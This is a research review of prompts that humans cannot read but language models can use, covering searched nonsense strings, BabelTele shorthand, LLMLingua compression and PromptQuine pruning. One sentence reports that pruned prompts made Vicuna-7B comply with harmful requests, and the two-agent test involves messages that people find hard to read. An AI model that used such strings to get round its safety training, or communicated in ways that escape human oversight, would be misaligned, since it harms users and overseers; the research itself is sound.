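# Whether prompts that humans cannot read still carry information for language models

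## What it means for a prompt to carry usable information

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, but researchers have also made many that people cannot read and that models respond to much as they respond to plain English. Some are shorthand that one model wrote for another, some are strings of symbols found by automatic search, and some are lists of numbers that match no words.

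*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical pair of prompts, the readable "Describe the star formation process." and the unreadable "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". A search program built the unreadable prompt piece by piece, keeping changes that made 100 sample answers to the readable one more probable. The researchers then compared the outputs that the two prompts produced in a small chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are (zero means identical). The unreadable prompt scored 4.4, making it a closer substitute for this model than "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a question that GPT-4 proposed from the same 100 answers, which scored 16.3.

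A human reader can pick "of stars" out of the string and guess the topic, though probably not the request. The string may contain the request in a form that the model can use and people cannot, or it may only make the model more likely to write about the birth of stars. The same uncertainty applies to every unreadable prompt, meaning any input whose content an ordinary reader cannot recover with normal reading effort.

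### What the model receives

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model takes it in. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, and each may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token in English and notes that "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare ones do not. In the vocabulary that *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) describes, "trumpet" is one token, but the tokenizer builds "flugelhorn" from smaller pieces. The nonsense about stars consists entirely of legitimate tokens, and only their order is strange.

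The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes embeddings geometrically, with tokens of similar meaning close together, so "trumpet" should be nearer to "violin" than to "mortgage". In OPT-1.3b, a small model that Meta released in 2022, each of the 50,265 tokens has an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Soft prompts use inputs that don't have to match any of these embeddings, since someone with access to the model's internals can feed it numbers that lie between tokens or far from all of them.

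The model uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a probability for every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model answers questions the same way, so after a four-option question one can read off the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D".

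Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes the context and the activity inside the network, but not the weights, which are the numbers set by training. A model is called frozen if its weights stay fixed during an experiment. If a frozen model answers a question wrongly under one prompt and correctly under another, with everything else held the same, then the change in prompt caused the change in answer.

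Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 before seeing each. Their geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of ten long English passages. The average was 9.63 for the passages, 11.32 for ordinary summaries of them, and 176.60 for a dense shorthand that a model had written to replace them.

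Perplexity measures how far a text departs from ordinary writing, and a model can still use a text whose perplexity is high. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested OPT-1.3b on recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. With prompts written by people, perplexity averaged about 400 and the model got 28.8% of the facts right. With five-token strings found by an automatic search, perplexity rose to about 30,000 and accuracy rose to 46.1%.

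### Effect, improvement and content

Discussions of strange prompts often conflate the claims that a prompt changes the model's output, that it improves the answers, and that it holds content. A prompt holds content if it contains something specific that the model can report, apply to new questions or translate back into plain words.

Changing a model's output is easy. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) that avoid all vocabulary of the task. Some of these prompts made frozen models keep choosing the first answer option. Others led the models to give wrong answers, or to answer arithmetic problems with even numbers. These are steering effects, meaning changes in behaviour that need not come from any content in the prompt.

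A prompt can also improve a model's answers without supplying any facts. When Batorski and colleagues used the same search to improve accuracy, the model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the unrelated prompts, against 59.8% with a standard prompt that tells the model to reason step by step. The knowledge needed for the right answers was in the model's weights or in the questions, and the prompts changed how well the model used it.

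Some cases fall in between. In the study by Kervadec and colleagues, placing the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of a location led the model to name the correct continent more reliably than the words "belongs to the continent of" did. The string plainly does not record where each place is, but the token "Antarctica" may well indicate what sort of answer to give. That would be a modest kind of content, like a fragment of a task description.

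It is easiest to tell whether a prompt carries information when the answer could not have come from anywhere else. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 invent facts about things that do not exist, such as "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." They then searched for a garbled version of this sentence and found a mix of code symbols and foreign word fragments, with "price", "Inc." and "20%" scattered through it. No model can have learned about GoldMine in training, so a model that sees only the garbled version and reports the size of the rise either took the figure from it or guessed correctly.

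### Measuring information for a particular reader

The theory of information that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 fits this problem badly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In that theory, the information that a text X gives about a quantity Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces this observer's uncertainty about Y. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with messages intercepted from an opponent and encrypted with a scheme such as RSA, which anyone could break given unlimited computation. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted messages hold as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, but an analyst needs the key to learn anything from them.

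Their remedy is to write the reader into the definition:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of predictors that the reader can use, where a predictor is any rule that turns an input into probabilities for the possible values of Y. H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader has X and uses the best predictor in V. It is the average, over many cases, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the reader has no input. Usable information is H_V(Y | ∅) minus H_V(Y | X), and it equals Shannon's information if V contains every possible predictor.

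Computation can increase the usable information in a text, although it cannot increase the information, in Shannon's sense, that the text holds about anything else. Shannon's theory includes a theorem, the data processing inequality, that rules this out. Decrypting the intercepted messages adds no facts, but it performs computation that the analyst's own predictors could not, and those predictors then succeed where they had failed. Xu and colleagues make the same point about image recognition, where each stage of a neural network turns raw pixels into features that a very simple predictor can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) later proposed a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

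Rewriting a prompt can make it more useful to one reader and less useful to another without adding any facts. Scrambling an English sentence reversibly preserves its Shannon information, but a human reader can use almost none of it. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model can use. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that cutting words out of clear worked examples until they look like gibberish can raise a model's scores, even though removing words cannot add Shannon information.

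Machines and humans can also differ in how much usable information they get from text that looks normal. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applied the measure to more than six million Etsy product listings. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings gained 0.143 bits of machine-usable information, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change. Y was an AI agent's decision whether to select a product, so the gain means that the listings became better predictors of that decision, not that they contained more facts about the products.

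### One question, worked through

A model with no relevant information about a four-option question gives each option a probability of 0.25, so its uncertainty about the right answer is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If adding a prompt before the question raises the probability of the right option to 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The prompt has therefore supplied about 1.85 bits of information.

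If the prompt had misled the model and lowered the right option's probability to 0.05, the remaining uncertainty would be 4.32 bits and the gain would be −2.32 bits. Measuring in bits also shows changes that accuracy misses. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the model still picks the right answer, as it did at 0.9, but the gain is only 0.68 bits. Most experiments on unreadable prompts report accuracy, so their results can hide a large loss of confidence.

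For one fixed model and one question, this calculation is the pointwise version of usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced the pointwise version to find which items in a dataset are hard for a model. Strictly, the original method compares two models, one fine-tuned (trained further) with the inputs and one fine-tuned with empty strings in their place. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a single frozen model and two prompts, one whose worked examples include the inputs and one whose examples leave them blank. This takes far less compute but is somewhat noisy. Estimates from different choices of examples correlated at 0.55 on average, and the paper advises comparing values with one another instead of trusting any single one.

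Switching to a frozen model makes it harder to tell how much information an unreadable prompt carries. In the full theory, the reader always uses the best predictor available and can ignore an unhelpful input. Usable information therefore never falls below zero on average, and an input that is statistically independent of the answers carries exactly zero bits about them. A system prompt that stays the same for every question is independent of the answers, so by the strict definition it carries no information about which option is right, however much it raises a frozen model's score. The score rises because the model was making poor use of the questions, or of its own knowledge, without the prompt. A gain in bits on a frozen model can therefore combine information from the prompt with better use of information that was already available, and we can't tell from the gain alone how much comes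 from each.

### The comparisons that any claim needs

Separating them requires controls. The simplest is to give the model no prompt, which shows how much it can do from memory and guesswork. The invented facts used by Duan and colleagues are useful because they lower this baseline towards chance.

The next control is random tokens. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested random replacements for the short string, usually "Answer:", that separates a text from its label in classification tasks. On GPT-2 Large, an early model, "Answer:" gave an average accuracy of 50.5% over nine tasks, and an unselected random string gave 46.9%. When the researchers drew 160 random strings for each task and kept the one that did best on 64 labelled examples, accuracy rose to 62.3%. The gain came from selection, since nobody had put any meaning into the strings. A prompt found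 by search therefore needs to be compared with the best of many random strings, chosen with a similar amount of searching, as well as with a single random one.

Shuffling the words of the readable original tests whether the model is just picking out keywords. Using questions about invented facts, Duan and colleagues compared three versions of each text on five models that were not used in the search. Average accuracy was 0.98 with the readable originals, 0.80 with the searched strings, and 0.54 with shuffled words and some special characters added. The models could therefore answer more than half of the questions from a jumble of the original words. The searched strings scored 26 percentage points higher than the shuffled words, and this margin, more than the 0.80 itself, needs an explanation beyond surviving keywords.

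The last comparison is with the readable original, which shows how much information the unreadable version has lost. When the purpose is to save space, the comparison should also include a readable summary of the same length, because a full-length original would make any short text look worse than it is.

Enough research exists on seven kinds of prompt to apply these tests to them. The unrelated system prompts are a borderline case because people can read every word of them but cannot tell from the words why they have the effect they do.

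| Kind of prompt | How it comes about | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written shorthand | One model condenses a text for another to read (Zhu and colleagues) | Abbreviations, symbols and scraps of several languages |
| Pruned examples | A search deletes words from worked examples (*Evolving Prompts In-Context*) | Broken fragments of the examples |
| Imitations of an ordinary prompt | A search looks for tokens that produce the same outputs (Melamed and colleagues) | Nonsense with a few related words |
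| Scrambled facts | A search looks for strings that models can translate back into a given text (Duan and colleagues) | Code symbols and word fragments around some key terms |
| Unrelated system prompts | A search keeps whichever off-topic prompts change the scores most (Batorski and colleagues) | Fluent English about something else |
| Soft prompts | Training adjusts vectors until the model performs a task | Numbers |
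| Compressed vectors | A model computes vectors from a particular text, to stand in for it | Numbers |

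## Text that models shorten for other models

Model-written shorthand first drew attention in early 2023 because GPT-4 lost track of long conversations. ChatGPT users found that they could ask it to compress a text into a short string, then paste the string into a new chat. That April, Albert's *How OpenAI took the fun out of GPT-4* reprinted the instruction that people were sharing. The instruction is to write a version from which GPT-4 itself can reconstruct the writer's intention. It permits mixed languages, abbreviations, symbols and emoji, and adds that the result "does not need to be human readable or understandable". Pirate Wires credits the discovery to a Twitter user, Victor Taelin. Another user, Greg Fodor, popularized it and named the shorthand Shogtongue.

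One user had GPT-4 shorten a piece of web code from 794 tokens to 368, and said that GPT-4 restored it perfectly in a new chat. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Invented Its Own Language*, GPT-4 wrote a story about rebels fighting shape-shifting monsters when given a string that Fodor posted, while GPT-3.5 could not interpret such strings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT made its own language to extend conversations, and it's getting freaky* reports that GPT-4 made fewer errors if the user also explained what the string was.

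None of these demonstrations had a control. A reporter for Pirate Wires had GPT-4 compress the chorus of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the chorus came back word for word in every session, though the full lyrics did not. GPT-4 very probably knew the chorus by heart, so a string that only identified the song would have been enough. Restoring a text within the same chat is even weaker evidence, because the original is still in the conversation.

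In *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*, Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful test on excerpts from ten published short stories. They had GPT-4 write its own instructions for compressing and restoring the text, and did the two steps in separate chats. GPT-4 removed 82.5% of the text on average, compared with about 47% for zlib, a standard lossless compression program. It did this by discarding key information, and how closely the restored text matched the original varied greatly between stories.

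Shortening text also saves fewer tokens than the drop in characters suggests. The forum post *Readability is mostly a waste of characters* describes a standard text-cleaning routine that removed 46% of a prompt's characters but only 14% of its tokens. Common words are already single tokens, so removing letters from them saves little and may even split them into more tokens.

### Deleting what a small model can predict

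A program can also shorten a prompt by only deleting words. In *LLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to choose the deletions. The program deletes tokens that the small model could easily predict from the preceding text, on the theory that a larger model could fill them in, and keeps the more surprising ones. It scores the prompt in segments of 100 tokens, each with the already shortened text in front of it, and sets a cut-off that meets the target length. By default it aims to keep at least 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, so most of the cuts fall on the worked examples in between.

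One of those examples is a word problem about a man called Sam who resells highlighter pens. The phrase "each with 30 highlighter pens inside, for $10 each box" is shortened to "each 30 highl pens inside, $10 each", which is still easy to read. But the line that works out Sam's costs becomes "bought boxes x0 offters", which few people could understand. GPT-4 still restored all nine steps of the solution, and Microsoft's blog post on the method, *LLMLingua*, describes the result as almost identical to the original.

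The original solution contains a mistake, and GPT-4's restored version repeats it. Sam repacks five boxes of 30 pens into packages of six, which makes 25 packages, but both versions count only five and arrive at a profit of $115 instead of $95. GPT-4 therefore did not simply solve the problem again. It either used the surviving fragments, which include "6lters/box" and the final answer, or remembered the example, which comes from a public collection.

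A second restoration was less accurate. The original lists six fruits and three musical instruments and asks how many fruits there are. Compression removed almost all of the list except "blackberry" but kept the closing line, "So the answer is 6". GPT-4 wrote a fluent problem with six fruits, three of which were not in the original, and no instruments. A fluent restoration can therefore contain invented details, and a reader without the original could not tell which ones they are.

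Jiang and colleagues then measured how well GPT-3.5 solved new problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. It got 78.85% right with the full prompt of 2,366 tokens, 77.33% with the prompt compressed to 117 tokens, and 48.75% with the instruction but no examples. An older deletion method that scores whole phrases left 157 tokens and gave 44.20%, worse than having no examples, so the choice of fragments matters a great deal. The examples show how to lay out a solution but hold no facts about the new problems. Enough of that layout evidently survives in the fragments to help GPT-3.5, even though it struggled to reconstruct the original prompts from them.

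In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the surprise score with a trained classifier. They first asked GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of council meetings only by removing words, without reordering them, abbreviating or using emojis. They then labelled every word of the originals as kept or discarded and trained a small classifier to predict the labels. In one of GPT-4's samples, the shortened version of an agenda item about three resolutions begins "City Manager Recommendation adopt three resolutions. Join California first program." Most people can read this, though the shortened version lists only two of the three resolutions. On questions about such meetings, GPT-3.5 scored 86.92% with the classifier's shortened transcripts, 87.75% with the full ones, which were three times as long, and 67.52% with transcripts shortened by the original LLMLingua.

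Later work supports the finding on quality, but not always the promised time savings. Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, ran more than 30,000 tests and found no statistically significant change in answer quality on summaries, code and questions. The overall speed-up was at most 18%, and only when prompt length, compression and hardware were well matched. Otherwise, the time spent compressing the prompt cancelled the gain.

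### BabelTele: telling a model to stop writing for people

Pan and colleagues banned abbreviations, emojis and new symbols. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues did the opposite, using an instruction much like the one that circulated on Twitter in 2023. They call the resulting shorthand BabelTele and present it as a test of what models can write and read, not as a competing compression product.

The compressor's default instruction is to write for "another equally intelligent LLM", ignore the grammar of any single language, and take the densest word from whichever language has it. The compressor may replace conjunctions, emotions and long sentences with emoji, logical symbols and punctuation. The result should keep every detail and be readable by any model without a codebook. Nobody trains the compressor or the reader for the task. In the tests on documents, the compressor works before anyone chooses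 the questions, so it can't save only the answers.

The paper includes the BabelTele version of a Chinese court judgment about a flat whose buyer never received an individual title certificate. The shorthand begins by labeling the buyer π, the developer Δ1, and the group of three people who did business under the developer's name Δ234. American lawyers commonly write π for plaintiff, Δ for defendant, and K for contract. The shorthand also uses K throughout.

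The shorthand for the first court's ruling on damages begins "LateCert: K silent", meaning that the contract set no penalty for a late certificate. It then cites a rule of the Supreme People's Court on the sale of new housing and continues "Base 368636*4.75%BankRate" and "Cap 3y pre-suit=>52531". The court charged the bank rate of 4.75% a year on the price of 368,636 yuan, for no more than the three years before the lawsuit. The total of 52,531 is correct to the nearest yuan, since 368,636 × 0.0475 × 3 = 52,530.63. Near the end, eight Chinese characters give the verdict in the standard wording for "appeal dismissed, original judgment upheld".

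BabelTele text has very high perplexity. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 9.63 on the original text to 176.60 on the BabelTele versions, or from about 3.3 to 7.5 bits per token. Seven other models, some of them far larger, gave the BabelTele versions perplexities between 109 and 301. Zhu and colleagues conclude that BabelTele is more than a summary or a shorthand. Perplexity alone can't establish that, because any method that removes predictable words will raise the average surprise of those that remain, as telegram style would to a lesser degree.

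### How much of the text survives

Zhu and colleagues' headline result is that BabelTele keeps 99.5% of "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity here means accuracy on questions about the text when models read the shortened version, relative to accuracy with the full text. When six models read one another's shorthand, 99.5% was the highest score among 36 pairings, and the average was about 88%.

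Comparing BabelTele with readable text of the same length is a fairer test of the idea. Zhu and colleagues compared it with ordinary summaries and with LLMLingua-2 at many lengths, using 2,128 questions from QuALITY, a set of long passages with four-option questions, and 2,586 questions about council meetings. They also used thirteen differently worded BabelTele instructions, so one lucky phrasing is unlikely to explain the results. Under strong compression, BabelTele preserved more accuracy than either alternative. Its lead was clearest on the council meetings, which Pan and colleagues had used to train LLMLingua-2, and more moderate on QuALITY. The comparison with summaries is more informative because the same large model wrote both texts, whereas LLMLingua-2 relies on a small classifier that can only delete words.

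Zhu and colleagues report exact figures for a comparison at nearly equal length in their test of agent memory. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, so it needs a record of what happened earlier. The test used LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, each split into dozens of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed every session separately, then answered questions from the four sessions that looked most relevant.

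| Form of the stored sessions | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2,819.5 | 64.81% |
| Ordinary summary | 1,365.6 | 61.05% |
| BabelTele | 1,382.2 | 62.53% |

BabelTele's advantage over the summary is 1.5 percentage points, for slightly more tokens. Giving up readability bought something here, but not much.

In the two-agent test, a pair of models worked on research tasks and compressed the messages they sent each other. When both were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the messages used 39% fewer tokens and the pair kept 96.6% of its uncompressed score. When Gemini was paired with GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 99.7%. The test compared compressed messages only with uncompressed ones, so readable summaries, which would be easier for people to oversee, might have done as well.

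Zhu and colleagues also tried BabelTele on collections of code averaging 1.65 million tokens, several times what the tested models can take in. They compared it with cutting off whatever did not fit, which is a weak baseline. Accuracy rose from 55.17% to 62.07% for Qwen3.6-Max, from 62.07% to 72.41% for GLM-5.1 and from 44.82% to 48.28% for a Kimi model. These percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 29, so the test may have had only 29 questions, in which case the models gained two, three and one correct answers.

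Zhu and colleagues report no run in which the models get the questions without any text, the control described in the previous section. A model may know some of the answers, because QuALITY and the council transcripts are public, or guess them from the options. That would not affect the comparisons between formats, because memory helps every format, but it would mean that "99.5% kept" overstates how much of the accuracy came from the shorthand.

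### Whether models share the code

If BabelTele were a private code, the model that wrote a text should read it best. The cross-reading test on 214 QuALITY questions can check this. The table gives each reader's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with the full passage, and the last column averages Zhu and colleagues' results over the five readers other than the writer.

| Writer of the shorthand | Kept by the writer itself | Kept by the other five, on average |
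|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemini | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen | 78.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi | 73.9% | 76.6% |

Three of the six models were worse at reading their own shorthand than the other models were on average. Accuracy depends much more on which model wrote the text than on which model reads it. Claude keeps 99.5% of its accuracy with GPT-5.4's text but only 80.8% with Kimi's, and every other model also does worst with Kimi's. The simplest explanation is that Kimi leaves out more of the information needed to answer the questions.

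Length accounts for part of this. On a separate set of long documents, GPT-5.4 removed the least text, about 75%, while Gemini removed over 95% and the other models removed between 80% and 90%. But every reader did better on QuALITY with Gemini's text than with Kimi's, even though Gemini cut the most from the long documents, so some models seem to be better at choosing what to keep.

Reading the shorthand no longer requires a leading model, as it seemed to in 2023. When five Qwen models of very different sizes read Gemini's BabelTele, their accuracy fell by 10.75 to 14.95 percentage points, and the drop did not shrink steadily with model size. The smallest model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 78.97% to 64.02%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

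### Do the extra reasoning tokens show decoding?

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and its length is a rough measure of effort. On QuALITY, DeepSeek averaged 473 reasoning tokens with the original passages and 2,493 with Kimi's shorthand, more than five times as many. DeepSeek may have been translating the shorthand back into ordinary language first.

Other pairings suggest that this explanation doesn't hold generally. GPT-5.4 kept 98% of its accuracy with its own shorthand and used 65 reasoning tokens, compared with 59 for the originals. A translation of a long passage would not fit in 65 tokens, so any decoding GPT-5.4 did must have happened inside the network as it read. On the set of longer documents, Gemini used about 40% fewer reasoning tokens with Qwen's shorthand than with the full text.

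Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning grows when evidence is missing or hard to find, because the model has to piece an answer together. In their tests, readable summaries lengthened reasoning about as much as LLMLingua-2's output did, though summaries contain no unfamiliar notation. Kimi needed 2.7 times its usual reasoning to read its own shorthand and still lost a quarter of its accuracy, which looks more like the effect of missing evidence than of an unfamiliar code. A direct test would be to expand the shorthand into plain English, without adding information, and give that to the same models. If their reasoning stayed long, the notation would not be the cause.

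### What the student readers show

The claim that people cannot read BabelTele rests on a small experiment. Zhu and colleagues paid university students to answer questions about ten QuALITY passages, three per passage, using either the original text or the shorthand. The students got fewer answers right with the shorthand and rated it harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate when given the same material.

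The test had only thirty questions, and Gemini had an advantage over the students because it had written the shorthand. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many students took part or which languages they knew, which is a serious omission because the text switches between English, Chinese and legal notation. They also gave the students no practice and no key to the symbols. The result still supports the limited conclusion that an ordinary reader making a normal effort loses much of what a model can get from the same text.

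No one has tested whether a multilingual reader with enough time could decode it, but the court judgment suggests that one often could. Every convention in the line about damages already existed among people, and a reader can check the interpretation against the arithmetic. A Chinese lawyer who reads English could probably work through the whole judgment in an afternoon. The instruction makes this more likely, because a text that any model can read without a codebook has to use conventions that the models share, and they learned most of those from human writing. On this view, the models' advantage is that they read faster and can read all the languages and notations, while each human reader knows a few.

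### A code that the model has to learn

Other compressed text is foreign to the model as well. Harvill, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens*, look for sequences of tokens that recur in a prompt and replace each one with a single new token, a meta-token, that has no fixed meaning. A dictionary at the start of the prompt lists what each meta-token stands for this time. A sequence of N tokens that occurs K times takes up N × K tokens. After the swap it takes 1 + N tokens in the dictionary and K in the text, so the swap pays whenever

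N × K > 1 + N + K

A three-token sequence that occurs three times, for example, goes from nine tokens to seven. A simple program can restore the original exactly.

However, the model has to learn to use the dictionary. Harvill and colleagues added 500 meta-tokens to the vocabulary of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, and fine-tuned it on a mixture of compressed and ordinary prompts. They tested it on random tree diagrams written as text, in which the number of spaces before a name shows its place in the tree. When asked to list everything directly below a given name, the model was right 99.82% of the time with ordinary text and 98.32% with meta-tokens, which shortened the input by 27%. When LLMLingua-2 deleted the same share of tokens instead, the model was right 36.58% of the time. Deletion works on meeting transcripts because most of the words are irrelevant to any one question, but deleting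 a space from a tree diagram can move a name to a different branch.

BabelTele loses details, sometimes many, but models can read it without extra training because it consists of pieces they have already learned. Meta-tokens, by contrast, preserve all the information in Shannon's sense, but the small model could use that information only after fine-tuning.

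## Example prompts that work better with words deleted

Programs such as LLMLingua delete words to make a prompt cheaper while trying to keep accuracy the same. *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, by Wang, Hu and Bing, introduces PromptQuine, a program that deletes words from prompts made of solved examples to increase accuracy.

### Learning a task from examples

These prompts rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that researchers first observed this ability widely in GPT-3, which sometimes matched models fine-tuned on thousands of examples.

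A test prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) labels two sentences about food "foo" and two snippets of reviews "bar", then gives a sentence about a steak, for which the right continuation is "foo". Nothing in ordinary English links food to "foo", so a model that reliably gets such prompts right must be inferring the rule from information in the examples.

Examples may convey much less when their labels are familiar. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that examples with correct labels worked significantly better than no examples, but that using random labels instead lowered accuracy only slightly. An example that labels a glowing review "terrible" still shows what the inputs look like and which words can serve as answers. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported in response that the effect of wrong labels varies with the wording of the prompt and the size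 of the model.

### Searching for a better prompt inside the prompt

Wang and colleagues start from their partial context hypothesis, which is that keeping only some of an ordinary prompt's tokens, in their original order, can work significantly better than using the whole prompt. The shortened prompts can even work as well as the nonsense strings that earlier programs such as *RLPrompt* (2022) assembled.

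In the simplest case, the prompt has no solved examples. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, OpenAI's InstructGPT got 78.7% right with "Let's think step by step" and 81.5% with an instruction to work the problem out "in a step by step way to be sure we have the right answer". Deleting words from that instruction to leave "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised accuracy to 86.7%.

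An intermediate version that dropped only "this", "in a" and "way" was still good English and scored 85.3%, so almost three quarters of the gain came before the grammar broke down. The paper doesn't say which problems guided the deletions, so some of the gain may come from testing the prompt on the same problems used to choose them.

To automate the pruning, the researchers treat a pruned prompt as a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks each token of the original as kept or deleted. A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ masks, so a prompt of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰, far too many to try.

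The simple way to search for shorter prompts is hill climbing. The program goes through the prompt from left to right, tries deleting each token in turn, and measures accuracy on 200 labelled examples. It accepts any deletion that keeps accuracy at or above about 96% of the best so far, because a small loss can make a later gain possible. It repeats the pass until no more deletions qualify, then returns the best prompt it found.

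Hill climbing gets stuck at prompts that no single deletion can improve, even though better prompts exist. This probably happens because a token's value depends on which other tokens remain. When the researchers ran a purely greedy version that tried the tokens in random order, different runs ended at different prompts, with widely varying accuracy. Checking every possible deletion before each step doesn't solve the problem. On a news-sorting task, it took 25.7 hours instead of 12 minutes and reached the same accuracy, 88.6%.

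PromptQuine therefore imitates natural selection by working on many prompts at once. It starts with 30 copies of the original. To produce an offspring, it picks a fifth of the population at random, copies the highest-scoring prompt among them, and deletes one to four random tokens from the copy. In the faster of its two versions, the best 30 of every 50 offspring replace the whole population. Parents are removed even if they scored higher, which stops one early success from taking over.

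To limit computation, the program scores each prompt during the search on only eight labelled examples per class. The score measures how far the probability of the right label exceeds that of the most probable wrong one. After scoring up to 10,000 prompts, the program tests the top 5% or 10% on all 200 labelled examples and keeps the most accurate.

### What the deletions gained

The main tests cover six classification tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting news by topic, with one solved example per class. The comparison includes EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, two programs that use a language model to evolve readable instructions. All figures are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on separate test questions.

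| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 69.6% |
| Shortened by LLMLingua | 68.1% |
| Shortened by LLMLingua-2 | 55.7% |
| Nonsense string from RLPrompt | 67.5% |
| Readable instruction from EvoPrompt | 73.6% |
| Readable instruction from Promptbreeder | 75.8% |
| Examples pruned by hill climbing | 74.8% |
| Examples pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% |

Promptbreeder gained 6.2 points with readable text, compared with PromptQuine's 7.9. A search can therefore get most of a gain this size without breaking the grammar. With four examples per class, the gap was wider, at 81.3% for PromptQuine and 75.2% for Promptbreeder, but PromptQuine had a much larger search budget in that test.

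The gains were also uneven. Accuracy on film reviews rose 0.3 points from 95.9%, while accuracy on telling subjective sentences from objective ones rose from 66.7% to 86.5%. One of the original examples for the second task describes a film about three roadworkers who find the world's biggest nugget. One pruned version of it reads "nug a about group three the's nug, instant million thinkView" and omits the label, "objective".

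Such gibberish does not always match or beat the leading optimisers, although the paper claims it does. With the older model GPT-2, PromptQuine scored only 66.7% on news sorting, while RLPrompt scored 75.3%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 75.4% to 79.5%. When it rewrote negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa, its combined score for meaning, tone and fluency rose from 54.4 to 61.0. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, one example cut to 57 tokens raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.4%, close to the 78.5% from eight intact examples totalling 1,961 tokens. But Qwen2-7B stayed at about 84% on the same problems and Mistral-7B at about 45%. Pruned examples also made Vicuna-7B comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time, up from about a third, but they had almost no effect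 on Llama-2-7B-chat.

Some pruned prompts remain fairly readable. For example, most people could answer the pruned maths question "there3 cars in parking and2 more cars, many cars in the lot?"

### Predicting which words to delete

The search would be unnecessary if it were possible to predict which tokens to delete. Wang and colleagues tried to predict this with attribution scores, which estimate how much each token contributes to a model's answer. Some of these scores come from gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in a token's embedding, and others from attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each token. With a good score, accuracy would rise as useless tokens were deleted, then fall once useful ones were deleted too. With GPT-2, accuracy rose and fell erratically instead.

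A poor ranking of the tokens could still yield a good prompt when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best one it produced along the way. With prompts chosen this way, one gradient method raised accuracy from 54.2% to 66.8% on film reviews and from 64.3% to 75.1% on the subjectivity task. Hill climbing reached 68.1% and 75.9%. The gradient method did clearly worse on five-level review ratings.

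The paper says that human intuition also fails at choosing which words to delete, but it reports no test with people. The closest evidence is the low score of LLMLingua-2, which learned from deletions that GPT-4 made according to the ordinary meaning of the text. Comparing it with PromptQuine isn't quite fair, because LLMLingua-2 removed 71% of the tokens and PromptQuine removed 53%.

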